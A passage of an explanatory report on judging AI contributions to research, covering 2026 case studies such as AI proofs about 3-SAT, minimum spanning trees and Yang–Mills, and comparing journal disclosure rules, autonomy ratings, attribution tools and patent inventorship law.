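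Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the exponential time hypothesis. For any base c above 1, even 1.0001, the new algorithm takes fewer than c^n steps once the number of variables, n, is large enough. It can also count the solutions, which is a harder problem than deciding whether any exist.

The paper's short provenance statement is more specific than most announcements. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with "no human input", using 14 million output tokens. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. Labels on Hexagon, the website that hosts the paper, describe the text as primarily AI-generated and say that people understand "some parts" of it.

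"No human input" can't include the choice of problem unless the model chose it unprompted, and the statement doesn't identify who set the task. The wording of the task also matters. Most researchers assumed the hypothesis was true, so a prompt asking for a faster algorithm would have steered the model away from what many people would have tried first. The First Proof questions that specified which answer to prove gave AI systems similar help.

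It is also unclear whether the 14 million tokens include failed runs. That is roughly ten million words, a lot for one person to read but not much computation for an AI company. If Anthropic had made 50 runs of that length and only one succeeded, the search would have taken 700 million tokens, and the 14 million figure would still be correct for the successful run.

People left much of the checking to software as well. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of the Lean proof as "written by AI models and reviewed by other instances of the same models". Lean checks a proof the same way whoever wrote it, so this is no reason to doubt the formal theorem. But Anthropic also relied on AI models to compare the Lean proof with the printed one, so someone who wants to reuse an idea from the printed argument has less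 assurance than someone who needs only the theorem.

The paper lists 92 references, on topics ranging from 3-SAT to the octonions, a system of eight-dimensional numbers. The list doesn't show which of these works the model used to find the algorithm. People and Claude may have added some of them later, while improving the presentation.

OpenAI's model independently refuted the same hypothesis, and OpenAI and Anthropic both announced their results on 26 October. Without Anthropic's model, computer scientists would still have learned that day that the hypothesis was false. The model's counterfactual contribution to the field was therefore close to zero, even though it may have needed no help. Mara was in a similar position when the group in Seoul had her theorem in draft, but here the rival was another AI.

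### Minimum spanning trees

Suppose Mara has a list of m cables she could lay between computers, each with a price, and wants the cheapest set that connects them all. Computer scientists call this set a minimum spanning tree. Any algorithm has to read the whole list, so none can do better than a running time proportional to m, known as linear time. Karger, Klein and Tarjan achieved this in 1995 with an algorithm that makes random choices. In 2000 Chazelle came very close without randomness. His running time exceeds linear time by a factor that grows with the network, but so slowly that it stays below 5 for any network anyone could build.

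On 23 November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm that closes the gap. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra) "with minimal human intellectual intervention", and described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed the algorithm that month in a blog post, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

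This is better evidence of AI contribution than a similar sentence from OpenAI would be, because researchers usually gain from claiming ideas and these three credited the AI instead. But the sentence covers only the main ideas, and "minimal" could mean a single hint like Mara's. Simplifying a proof can also take a new idea, such as a lemma that replaces ten pages of case analysis, and that lemma may be the part other researchers use. Publishing the model's first correct proof next to the final version would let readers see how much the three changed.

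Astra is also a public model, so other people could give it the same problem and count how often it succeeds. They would have to stop it from searching the web, where it could now find the answer. Nobody outside OpenAI could run this test on the internal model that disproved the unit distance conjecture.

In 2002 Pettie and Ramachandran published an algorithm that they proved to be as fast as possible, up to a constant factor, but they could not determine its running time. If linear time is possible under the same rules, their algorithm already runs in linear time. In that case, the AI's main contribution was to show that linear time is possible, not to provide the first algorithm that achieves it.

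### Yang–Mills and the credit for earlier work

In 1954 Yang and Mills wrote down a type of theory that physicists now use to describe the strong nuclear force, which binds quarks together. Physicists calculate with the quantum version successfully, but nobody had proved that a mathematically well-defined theory underlies the calculations in four dimensions, three of space and one of time. *Yang-Mills Exists* (4gravitons, 2026) calls this a longstanding problem in mathematical physics. OpenAI announced a proof in late October 2026.

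OpenAI gave its proof of the existence of quantum Yang-Mills theory to a committee of five physicists and mathematicians, chaired by David Gross, instead of publishing it immediately. A group of nine mathematicians called for its release without delay (Lausson, 2026, *« Aucune raison scientifique de retarder » la preuve*). On 3 November the committee said in its second statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), that it was comparing the definitions in the Lean proof with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. A week later the proof began to appear online, with one part still missing (Lausson, 2026, *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI*).

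The committee reported two problems in its fourth statement, on 25 November. Douglas and colleagues write that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee devised stronger tests, and the proof passed them. Douglas and colleagues also write that the earlier work the construction relies on is "not properly credited".

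Their statement doesn't name that work or its authors, so it doesn't show how much remained for the AI to do. OpenAI's system may have completed a construction that people had nearly finished, or it may have taken one ingredient from them and supplied the rest. The result would be equally correct in both cases, but the AI's contribution would be much larger in the second.

Lean can't detect this kind of problem, because a borrowed step follows just as well as an original one. The mathematician Olga Holtz wrote of another OpenAI proof that verification in Lean "cannot, by itself, settle scientific credit", as Torres (2026) reports in *No. 025*. An interaction log doesn't help much either, because a model can reproduce an idea from its training data without naming the source. The best available method is for specialists to read the argument and compare it with the literature. In the fourth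 statement, Douglas and colleagues gave the missing credit as one reason to hold such material back for a short, fixed period and then release it with an account of what it establishes. But during the delay only five people could read the proof, so other researchers couldn't check whether it used their work.

The proof that Holtz was writing about concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, and a fuller account of earlier work can change how its result is judged. OpenAI's agents took 88 hours, but the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had by then spent about a year on related problems, with help from Claude, OpenAI's Codex and other models. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI's maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026), Buckmaster says that the pair obtained key results on 15 August and had a first AI-generated proof verified in Lean on 22 August.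 OpenAI says that it started on 1 September, after hearing rumours that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved, and finished on 5 September.

Even a vague rumour can steer research. A company can learn from it which problems are worth a large amount of computing power, and that an existing approach may be enough to solve them. A rumour that includes the approach is close to a hint. OpenAI says it tried several problems, which suggests that it did not know exactly where to look.

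Buckmaster credited the underlying ideas to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, rather than to himself or any language model. The two had studied how outside forces can make the motion of a fluid break down. An essay by an anonymous Belgian researcher, *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), contrasts his attribution with OpenAI's manuscript, which lists only "OPENAI" as its author. From that label, a reader can't tell where the strategy came from, or what OpenAI's staff did and what its agents did.

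Unpublished earlier work can also reach a model. Torres reports that the mathematicians Andreas Thom and Gabor Kun believe OpenAI's model learned from their ChatGPT conversations about a group theory problem, one of the ten that OpenAI announced as solved in August. Outsiders can't test this suspicion without knowing which conversations OpenAI used for training.

### What a single case can establish

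A case report can show that something is possible. If a model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis without a human idea, then AI can make discoveries of that size without one, however many other runs failed. This holds only if the result is correct and the account of how it came about is true. Anyone can check the Jacobian map, but readers have only Anthropic's account of what happened during the 3-SAT run.

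These five cases leave out the failures, so they can't show how often AI succeeds. The number of problems behind OpenAI's 722 manuscripts is a better guide.

Each of the five results is an object, such as an arrangement of points, a map, an algorithm or a theory, rather than a proof that no such object exists. AI may be especially good at finding objects. But such results are also easy to announce and often easy to check, so they may be overrepresented among the cases people hear about. A larger collection of successes would have the same bias.

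Case reports are also weak evidence about what would have happened without the AI. The unit distance conjecture had stood for 80 years. Laplace's rule of succession, which can estimate the chance of something that has not happened before, gives a 1 in 82 chance (about 1.2 per cent) of a disproof in the following year. On that basis, the model probably brought the disproof forward by many years, but the rule assumes that the next year will be like the previous 80. By 2026 several companies were testing models on Erdős's problems, and if OpenAI's had failed, another might have succeeded within months. The 3-SAT result shows that this can happen.

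The table shows how well the accounts of each case answer the six questions. "Unknown" means that the accounts cited for that case don't give the answer, though it may be available elsewhere. Every account explains who or what checked the result, which readers need to know before they can believe it. None gives a full count of attempts, which could only make the success look less impressive.

| Question | Unit distance | Jacobian | 3-SAT | Spanning trees | Yang–Mills |
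| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who chose the problem? | Disclosed | Disclosed | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| What did the prompt contain? | Partly disclosed | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| How many attempts? | Partly disclosed | Unknown | Partly disclosed | Unknown | Unknown |
| Who intervened? | Partly disclosed | Partly disclosed | Disclosed | Partly disclosed | Unknown |
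| Who checked? | Disclosed | Disclosed | Disclosed | Disclosed | Disclosed |
| What earlier human work? | Disclosed | Unknown | Partly disclosed | Unknown | Partly disclosed |

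## Disclosure, authorship and inventorship rules

A company announcing a result on its own website can choose what to disclose. Researchers who publish in journals have to follow rules about AI that cover who can be an author and what authors must disclose. Patent law has separate rules about who can be an inventor.

### Why an AI can't be an author

The main publishing bodies agree that an AI system can't be an author, because an author has to answer for the work. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, explains in *Use of AI by Authors* that chatbots can't be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, adds that an AI can't declare a conflict of interest or manage a copyright agreement because it is not a legal entity. Science,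 Nature and ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, also bar AI authors, while NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, holds the human authors responsible for everything in a paper.

Mathematicians and computer scientists usually post their papers on arXiv, a public repository, before peer review. arXiv doesn't accept AI programs as authors, partly because a program can't agree to the site's terms and conditions (UKSG, 2023). Under arXiv's code of conduct, each human author takes full responsibility for the whole paper, "irrespective of how the contents were generated" (quoted in Research Information).

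In May 2026 arXiv announced a penalty for authors who clearly haven't checked an AI's output. According to 404 Media, they face a one-year ban, after which arXiv will accept their papers only once a peer-reviewed venue has. The penalty requires incontrovertible evidence, such as references to papers that don't exist or a chatbot's leftover offer to make changes. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed the ban but warned that it may be impossible to police at scale. The ban also catches only careless authors, so someone who checks the references and deletes the chatbot's remarks can still present its ideas as their own.

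Holding people responsible for a paper doesn't show who had the ideas in it. Mara would be the sole author of her cable paper whether she or the agent had thought of counting cuts. Lu, Karanjai and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Publication*, point out that a person can also take responsibility for AI output they neither directed nor verified. Caparelli Piochi, in *Credit Where Credit Is Due*, a poster for ICML 2026, suggests that when nobody can explain an AI's reasoning, authors should answer for how they validated the result instead. This works well for an attack on a cipher, because people can run it. It helps less with a long proof in ordinary prose, because validating one means following its reasoning.

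### What authors have to disclose

The bodies differ more on disclosure.

| Body | What authors have to disclose |
| --- | --- |
| ICMJE | Which AI tool they used and for what purpose |
| COPE | Which tool they used and how, in the methods section |
| Springer Nature, the publisher of Nature | AI used in the research, in the methods section, and AI used in writing, including copy editing, in a declaration at the end |
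| Science | AI used for drafting, translation, data analysis or changing what code does, but not for polishing language or searching the literature |
| arXiv | Significant use of AI that generates text |
| NeurIPS (2025 rules) | AI that was important to the method, including AI used to prove theorems, but not AI used for editing |

ICMJE added a section on AI to its recommendations in January 2026 and warns that hiding AI use may count as misconduct. This report's information on the rules at *Science* comes from Manusights, a commercial guide for authors. The journal banned all AI-written text until November 2023, according to Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers* (2023).

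Caparelli Piochi objects that journals and conferences treat AI use as a single checkbox, so a grammar check and an AI-generated hypothesis trigger the same disclosure and readers can't tell which happened. This is a fair objection to rules that cover only whether authors used AI, but several bodies now ask for more than that.

*Springer Nature journal policies* (August 2026) sorts uses of AI into three colours. Green covers polishing language and suggesting how to structure a paper. Amber covers suggesting experiments and finding patterns in data, which authors may do if they disclose it and a person oversees the work. Red covers banned uses, such as presenting an AI's hypothesis as a person's. The scheme clearly separates a grammar check from a hypothesis, but it is hard to apply to a paper whose authors disclose that all its ideas came from an AI. Several red examples involve concealment,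 which suggests that such a paper would be acceptable. But the policy also forbids letting AI determine a paper's conclusions, so an editor could reasonably reject it.

Sorting AI use by type can also miss how much it mattered. Science exempts literature searches from disclosure, but a search could find a forgotten lemma that removes the main obstacle in Mara's proof. She would have to declare using AI to draft her acknowledgements, even though that added nothing to the mathematics.

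Caparelli Piochi proposes four levels of AI involvement: tool, assistant, collaborator and autonomous discoverer. A tool would be mentioned in the methods section. For an autonomous discoverer, the paper would have to include a section on the AI's contribution and state which people are responsible for which parts of the work. The scheme assumes that an AI's autonomy, its intellectual contribution and the obscurity of its reasoning increase together, but often they don't. For example, a chatbot can supply the key idea in a single reply, while an agent that cleans data unattended for a week may contribute no ideas.

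### How many authors comply

Few authors disclose any use of AI. Awesome Capital's *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) summarises two research letters that found disclosure rates of 3.3 to 5.7 per cent among authors submitting to the JAMA Network and BMJ medical journals. At the JAMA journals, the most common disclosed use was correcting or refining language (68 per cent). Lu and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 75,000 papers published since 2023, in which about 0.1 per cent (roughly 75 papers) explicitly disclosed AI use, although 70 per cent of journals had adopted disclosure policies.

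These rates alone don't measure compliance, because some authors didn't use AI and others used it in ways that needed no disclosure. A compliance rate also requires an estimate of how many authors used AI. Caparelli Piochi cites a study of 950,000 papers that put AI use at 9 to 16 per cent and disclosure at under 3 per cent. If both figures are right, at most a third of the authors who used AI disclosed it, and possibly fewer than a fifth did. The papers date from 2023 and 2024, and AI use has almost certainly grown since. Studies like this one usually look for words that AI models overuse, so they would miss an AI's proof that a person had rewritten.

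Software that detects AI-written text is a poor basis for enforcement. Lu and colleagues report that OpenAI's 2023 detector recognised 26 per cent of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of human ones. If a journal had run it on 1,000 papers, 200 of them written by AI, it would have flagged 52 of the AI-written papers and 72 of the human-written ones, so most of the flags would have been wrong. Better detectors would make fewer errors, but identifying who wrote the text would still not show who had the ideas.

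Lu and colleagues think authors stay silent because disclosure carries a stigma and brings no reward. Programmers behave similarly. IBM Research's *AI is changing how we work* reports that IBM asks its developers to mark code they wrote with an AI assistant, and that some said they would be embarrassed if colleagues knew they had used one.

### Levels of autonomy and interaction cards

Google DeepMind's mathematicians wanted a more informative label for their own papers. Feng and colleagues rate each result on two scales, partly modelled on the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. The first is autonomy:

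- **H:** the core mathematics is human, and the AI's part is minor or something the authors could have supplied themselves.
- **C:** people and AI both contributed something essential.
- **A:** the AI generated all the core mathematics without essential human intervention.

The second scale rates mathematical significance from 0 (suitable for a student exercise) to 4 (a landmark of generational importance). Level 2 covers work publishable in a respectable research journal, and level 3 is for work in the five leading ones. Rating autonomy and significance separately keeps a highly autonomous result from being mistaken for a significant one. For example, three of Aletheia's four new solutions to Erdős problems are rated A0, and the other is rated A1.

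Feng and colleagues also publish an interaction card for some papers, a short record of what people asked and what the AI returned. The table summarises two of these cards. The first is for Aletheia's arithmetic geometry calculation, which they rate A2. The second is for a paper they rate C2, which proves inequalities about a model of gas molecules on a network where no two molecules of the same type can occupy neighbouring points.

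| | Arithmetic geometry (A2) | Gas molecules (C2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First request | Calculate certain constants for one family of groups | Prove an inequality |
| AI's answer | Fully correct solution | Fully correct solution |
| Second request | Do the same for another family | Extend the result to a harder case |
| AI's answer | Fully correct solution | Outline with the crucial ideas |
| Last stage | Same request and success for a third family | People work out the details and find simpler proofs |

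In the gas paper, Aletheia suggested the strategy and the mathematicians Joonkyung Lee and Jaehyeon Seo made it rigorous, which reverses the usual roles. They sometimes kept only the AI's statement of a lemma and proved it themselves. Readers can see this division of labour on the card in a few seconds, but not from the letter C or a single figure for the AI's share.

The cards leave out some of the selection among models' answers. Lee and Seo also gave the prompt for the harder case to other models, and found only Aletheia's answer useful. Feng and colleagues mention this in a footnote, but not on the card. Another card shows a tidy exchange between people and AI about generalising an Erdős problem, but when the team later tried to repeat that work with a different system, it found the original interaction "too messy to replicate exactly". For the gas paper, the card attributes the first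 proof to Gemini 3 Deep Think, while the text attributes it to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Google DeepMind has posted the raw prompts and outputs, so readers can check the cards against them.

The autonomy levels don't measure counterfactual contribution. Feng and colleagues rate a paper H if talking to an AI leads a mathematician to the key idea but the AI contributes no mathematics of its own, even if the research would never have happened without the AI. This is reasonable for a label about where the mathematics came from, but a funder deciding whether AI was worth paying for would need a different one.

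### Contributor roles and attribution statements

Many journals already ask authors to state who filled each of the 14 roles in the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT), which include conceptualization, methodology and investigation. Adding a column for AI would be an easy way to make disclosures more specific. For the cable paper, Mara might list herself under conceptualization and the agent under formal analysis. But "conceptualization" could mean anything from copying a question from a list of open problems to inventing a new field. Lu and colleagues similarly criticize CRediT for recording who filled a role but not whether an AI could have filled it just as well.

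Users of IBM's AI Attribution Toolkit, which drew on CRediT, answer questions about how much of the work the person did relative to the AI, what the AI contributed, and who reviewed and approved the result. The toolkit turns their answers into a standard statement. The IBM researchers who developed it attached the shortest version, "AIA No AI 1.0", to their own paper. The toolkit is voluntary and relies on honest answers. Its question about the relative amount of work would also tend to undervalue Mara's two sentences about cuts, although the question about what the AI contributed could correct for that.

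The toolkit grew out of a survey of 155 IBM employees, reported in *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?* (He, Houde and Weisz, 2025). Each participant imagined writing a document at work with a partner. The researchers randomly told about half of them that the partner was an AI and the rest that it was a colleague. Participants then rated how much credit the partner deserved for various contributions, on a scale from −3 (the participant is the sole author) to +3 (the partner is the sole author), with 0 meaning equal authorship.

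| What the partner does | Average credit for an AI | Average credit for a colleague |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Corrects spelling and grammar | −2.74 | −2.15 |
| Adds new ideas | −1.03 | −0.79 |
| Writes half the text | −0.67 | −0.16 |
| Writes all the text | 2.05 | 2.70 |

Participants gave an AI less credit than a colleague for nearly every kind of contribution. Some thought a person deserved more because people work harder, or because a person has to start the project and answer for it. The gap for new ideas was small enough to be due to chance, which matters for research because ideas there often count for more than text. The participants judged imaginary office documents at one technology company, so the survey is only indirect evidence about how scientists would divide credit for a theorem.

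If scientists share this tendency, it could affect even honest disclosures. Mara might sincerely call a lemma "assistance" if it came from the agent, but a reason for joint authorship if it came from a colleague. Asking her what the agent produced, rather than how much credit it deserves, would make this less likely.

### Grading a paper by what AI could already do

Lu and colleagues propose grading papers in a way that depends less on authors' honesty. Reviewers would first judge quality as they do now, without regard to who or what did the work. They would then ask whether the best AI pipeline available when the authors submitted the paper could have produced the contribution. (A pipeline here is a system that takes a project from the literature to a finished manuscript.)

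- **Category A:** a pipeline could have reached the paper's formulation of the problem from the existing literature.
- **Category B:** the work needed human direction at identifiable stages that pipelines handle poorly.
- **Category C:** the work's formulation needed a leap that pipelines can't yet reliably make, such as treating an anomaly as a sign that the field's consensus is wrong.

One of their examples concerns social media and depression in teenagers. Testing whether a known statistical model works on a public dataset is category A. Suppose a pipeline then reports that the link between social media use and depression is weaker in some cultures. Someone who realises that stigma may make teenagers there less willing to admit to depression has made a category B contribution. The realisation changes the question from whether the effect exists in other cultures to whether the questionnaire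 measures the same thing in them.

The grade applies to the work rather than to whoever did it. A routine analysis gets an A even if a person did it entirely by hand, and an unexpected leap could get a C even if an AI made it. Lu and colleagues accept this because they consider it worse to deny a C to a real advance than to give one to an AI's work. The categories therefore measure how far a paper goes beyond current AI, which makes them weak evidence about who did the work.

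To help reviewers judge what AI can do, Lu and colleagues want each field to run the best pipelines on agreed problems every quarter and publish the top results. First Proof gives a rough idea of whether quarterly is often enough. The leading OpenAI model that the organisers tested without a special harness solved five of ten questions in June 2026 and seven of ten in October. That is a rise of about five percentage points a month, though the two sets were small and had different questions. At that rate, reviewers relying on a three-month-old benchmark would wrongly think that about 15 per cent of questions like these were beyond AI, and an annual benchmark would be almost no use to them.

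Slow peer review causes a different problem. Feng and colleagues note that reviewing a mathematics paper typically takes more than a year. Under the proposal, a paper from June 2026 is still judged against the AI of June 2026, which is fair to its author, but a reviewer in late 2027 has to imagine what an obsolete system would have done. Archived results help if the benchmark included a similar problem. Otherwise, someone would have to run the old system again, and its maker may have withdrawn it. Lu and colleagues would let people challenge a grade by running the best available pipeline on only the evidence that existed at submission, but a newer model may have been trained on the paper itself.

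Unreleased models are even harder to handle. When OpenAI's internal model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a benchmark of public systems would probably have indicated that the result was beyond AI's abilities. Lu and colleagues would require companies to disclose when their private systems are much better than the ones they enter in the benchmark. This is sensible, but it relies on companies to be honest, and the proposal was meant to reduce reliance on honesty.

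Lu and colleagues' proposal requires a grade at submission, but they say the leaps that belong in Category C can be certified only in retrospect, because most reviewers would at first find them poorly supported. Their examples come from history and include the theory of cognitive dissonance. More frequent benchmarks can't fix this problem. The lower boundary seems more practical, since reviewers can compare a paper with actual AI output. So far, Lu and colleagues have tried the scheme only on two invented submissions, so nobody knows how often real reviewers would agree.

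### A conference for AI authors

The October 2025 Agents4Science conference, which Stanford researchers helped organise, reversed the usual authorship rule by requiring every paper to have an AI as first author, with people as co-authors. AI systems wrote the initial reviews, and human experts helped choose among the best papers. The conference received more than 300 submissions and accepted 48.

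Authors also had to rate the AI's involvement in four stages: developing the hypothesis, designing and running the experiments, analysing the data, and writing. The four possible ratings ran from "human-generated" (people did at least 95 per cent of the stage) to "AI-generated" (the AI did more than 95 per cent). This improves on a single checkbox because a paper can get different ratings for its hypothesis and its writing. But the conference didn't specify how to measure 95 per cent of a hypothesis, so two teams that worked the same way could choose different ratings.

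The entry requirement also gave authors a reason to favour the AI in their ratings, because a team that had done most of the thinking could enter only by listing it as first author. The ratings are therefore better evidence of how participants described their work than of how much science AI does elsewhere. The 48 acceptances show that reviewers found the papers good enough for this conference, but not how much people had steered them.

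### Who conceived an invention

Under US patent law, an inventor is someone who conceived the invention, meaning they formed a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. The idea has to be clear enough that someone with ordinary skill in the field could put it into practice without extensive research.

Mara can't patent a theorem, but suppose her work on cables leads to a new method for rerouting traffic when several cables fail. If she works out the method and the agent only writes the program, she conceived the invention. If she only tells the agent to count cuts, and the agent designs the method, her claim to have conceived it is much weaker. Conception requires a definite idea of a working invention, and her hint only gives the agent a promising line of research. It could fall short of conception even if the agent fails every time without it.

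A federal appeals court ruled in 2022, in *Thaler v. Vidal*, that only a human can be an inventor under US patent law. The ruling did not settle how much a person has to do when an AI helps. In February 2024 the US Patent and Trademark Office issued guidance that required a person to have contributed significantly, borrowing the test that courts use to decide which members of a human team are joint inventors. The office withdrew that guidance in November 2025 and now treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment or a database. It applies the ordinary test of whether a person conceived the invention, and uses the test for joint inventors only when two or more people worked on an invention.

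Under the new guidance, Mara's contribution doesn't have to be compared with the agent's as it would be with a colleague's. But the guidance doesn't make her the inventor of whatever the agent produces. If the agent had the complete idea and no person did, nobody can properly be named as the inventor. Mara could still be the sole author of a paper about the same method if she answered for its contents, because authorship and inventorship have different requirements.

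Applicants don't have to report every use of AI. Under the patent office guidance that He and colleagues quote, they must disclose information about AI use if it is "material to patentability". A spelling correction wouldn't be material, but a log showing that the agent proposed the whole method before Mara mentioned any of it could well be.

### What a disclosure can prove

Authors write their own disclosures, and they may gain by overstating either the human's or the AI's contribution. A patent applicant needs a human inventor, and a scientist may fear looking less skilled, so both may overstate the human's part. An AI company benefits from making its product seem more capable. Feng and colleagues, who work for one, add that mathematicians also have a reason to exaggerate the AI's part, because doing so brings them much more publicity.

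A disclosure is more convincing when it goes against its writer's interests, as the one about minimum spanning trees seemed to. But those interests can be hard for outsiders to judge. A mathematician who credits an AI with all the ideas may be giving up credit for a theorem to be part of a much bigger news story.

If the prompts and outputs are published and the model is public, readers can run the same prompts and see whether the model produces similar ideas. But they can't tell from the records where Mara got an idea she typed in, and she could publish only the successful session. The company that runs the model could confirm that a log is genuine and list the other sessions from her account, but not her sessions with a competitor's model.

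In disputes over who conceived an invention, US courts generally don't accept an inventor's word alone. They look for other evidence, such as dated notebooks or a colleague's testimony. A journal could ask for similar evidence when someone disputes the origin of an important result, without having to audit every paper.

A useful disclosure for the cable paper would need only a few sentences. Mara could say that she chose twelve questions from the literature and that the agent's first attempt at each one failed. She could add that she found the error in its cable proof and suggested counting cuts, that two of the next five runs succeeded, and that she published the shorter proof. If she attached the prompts, a reader could rerun the agent without her suggestion.
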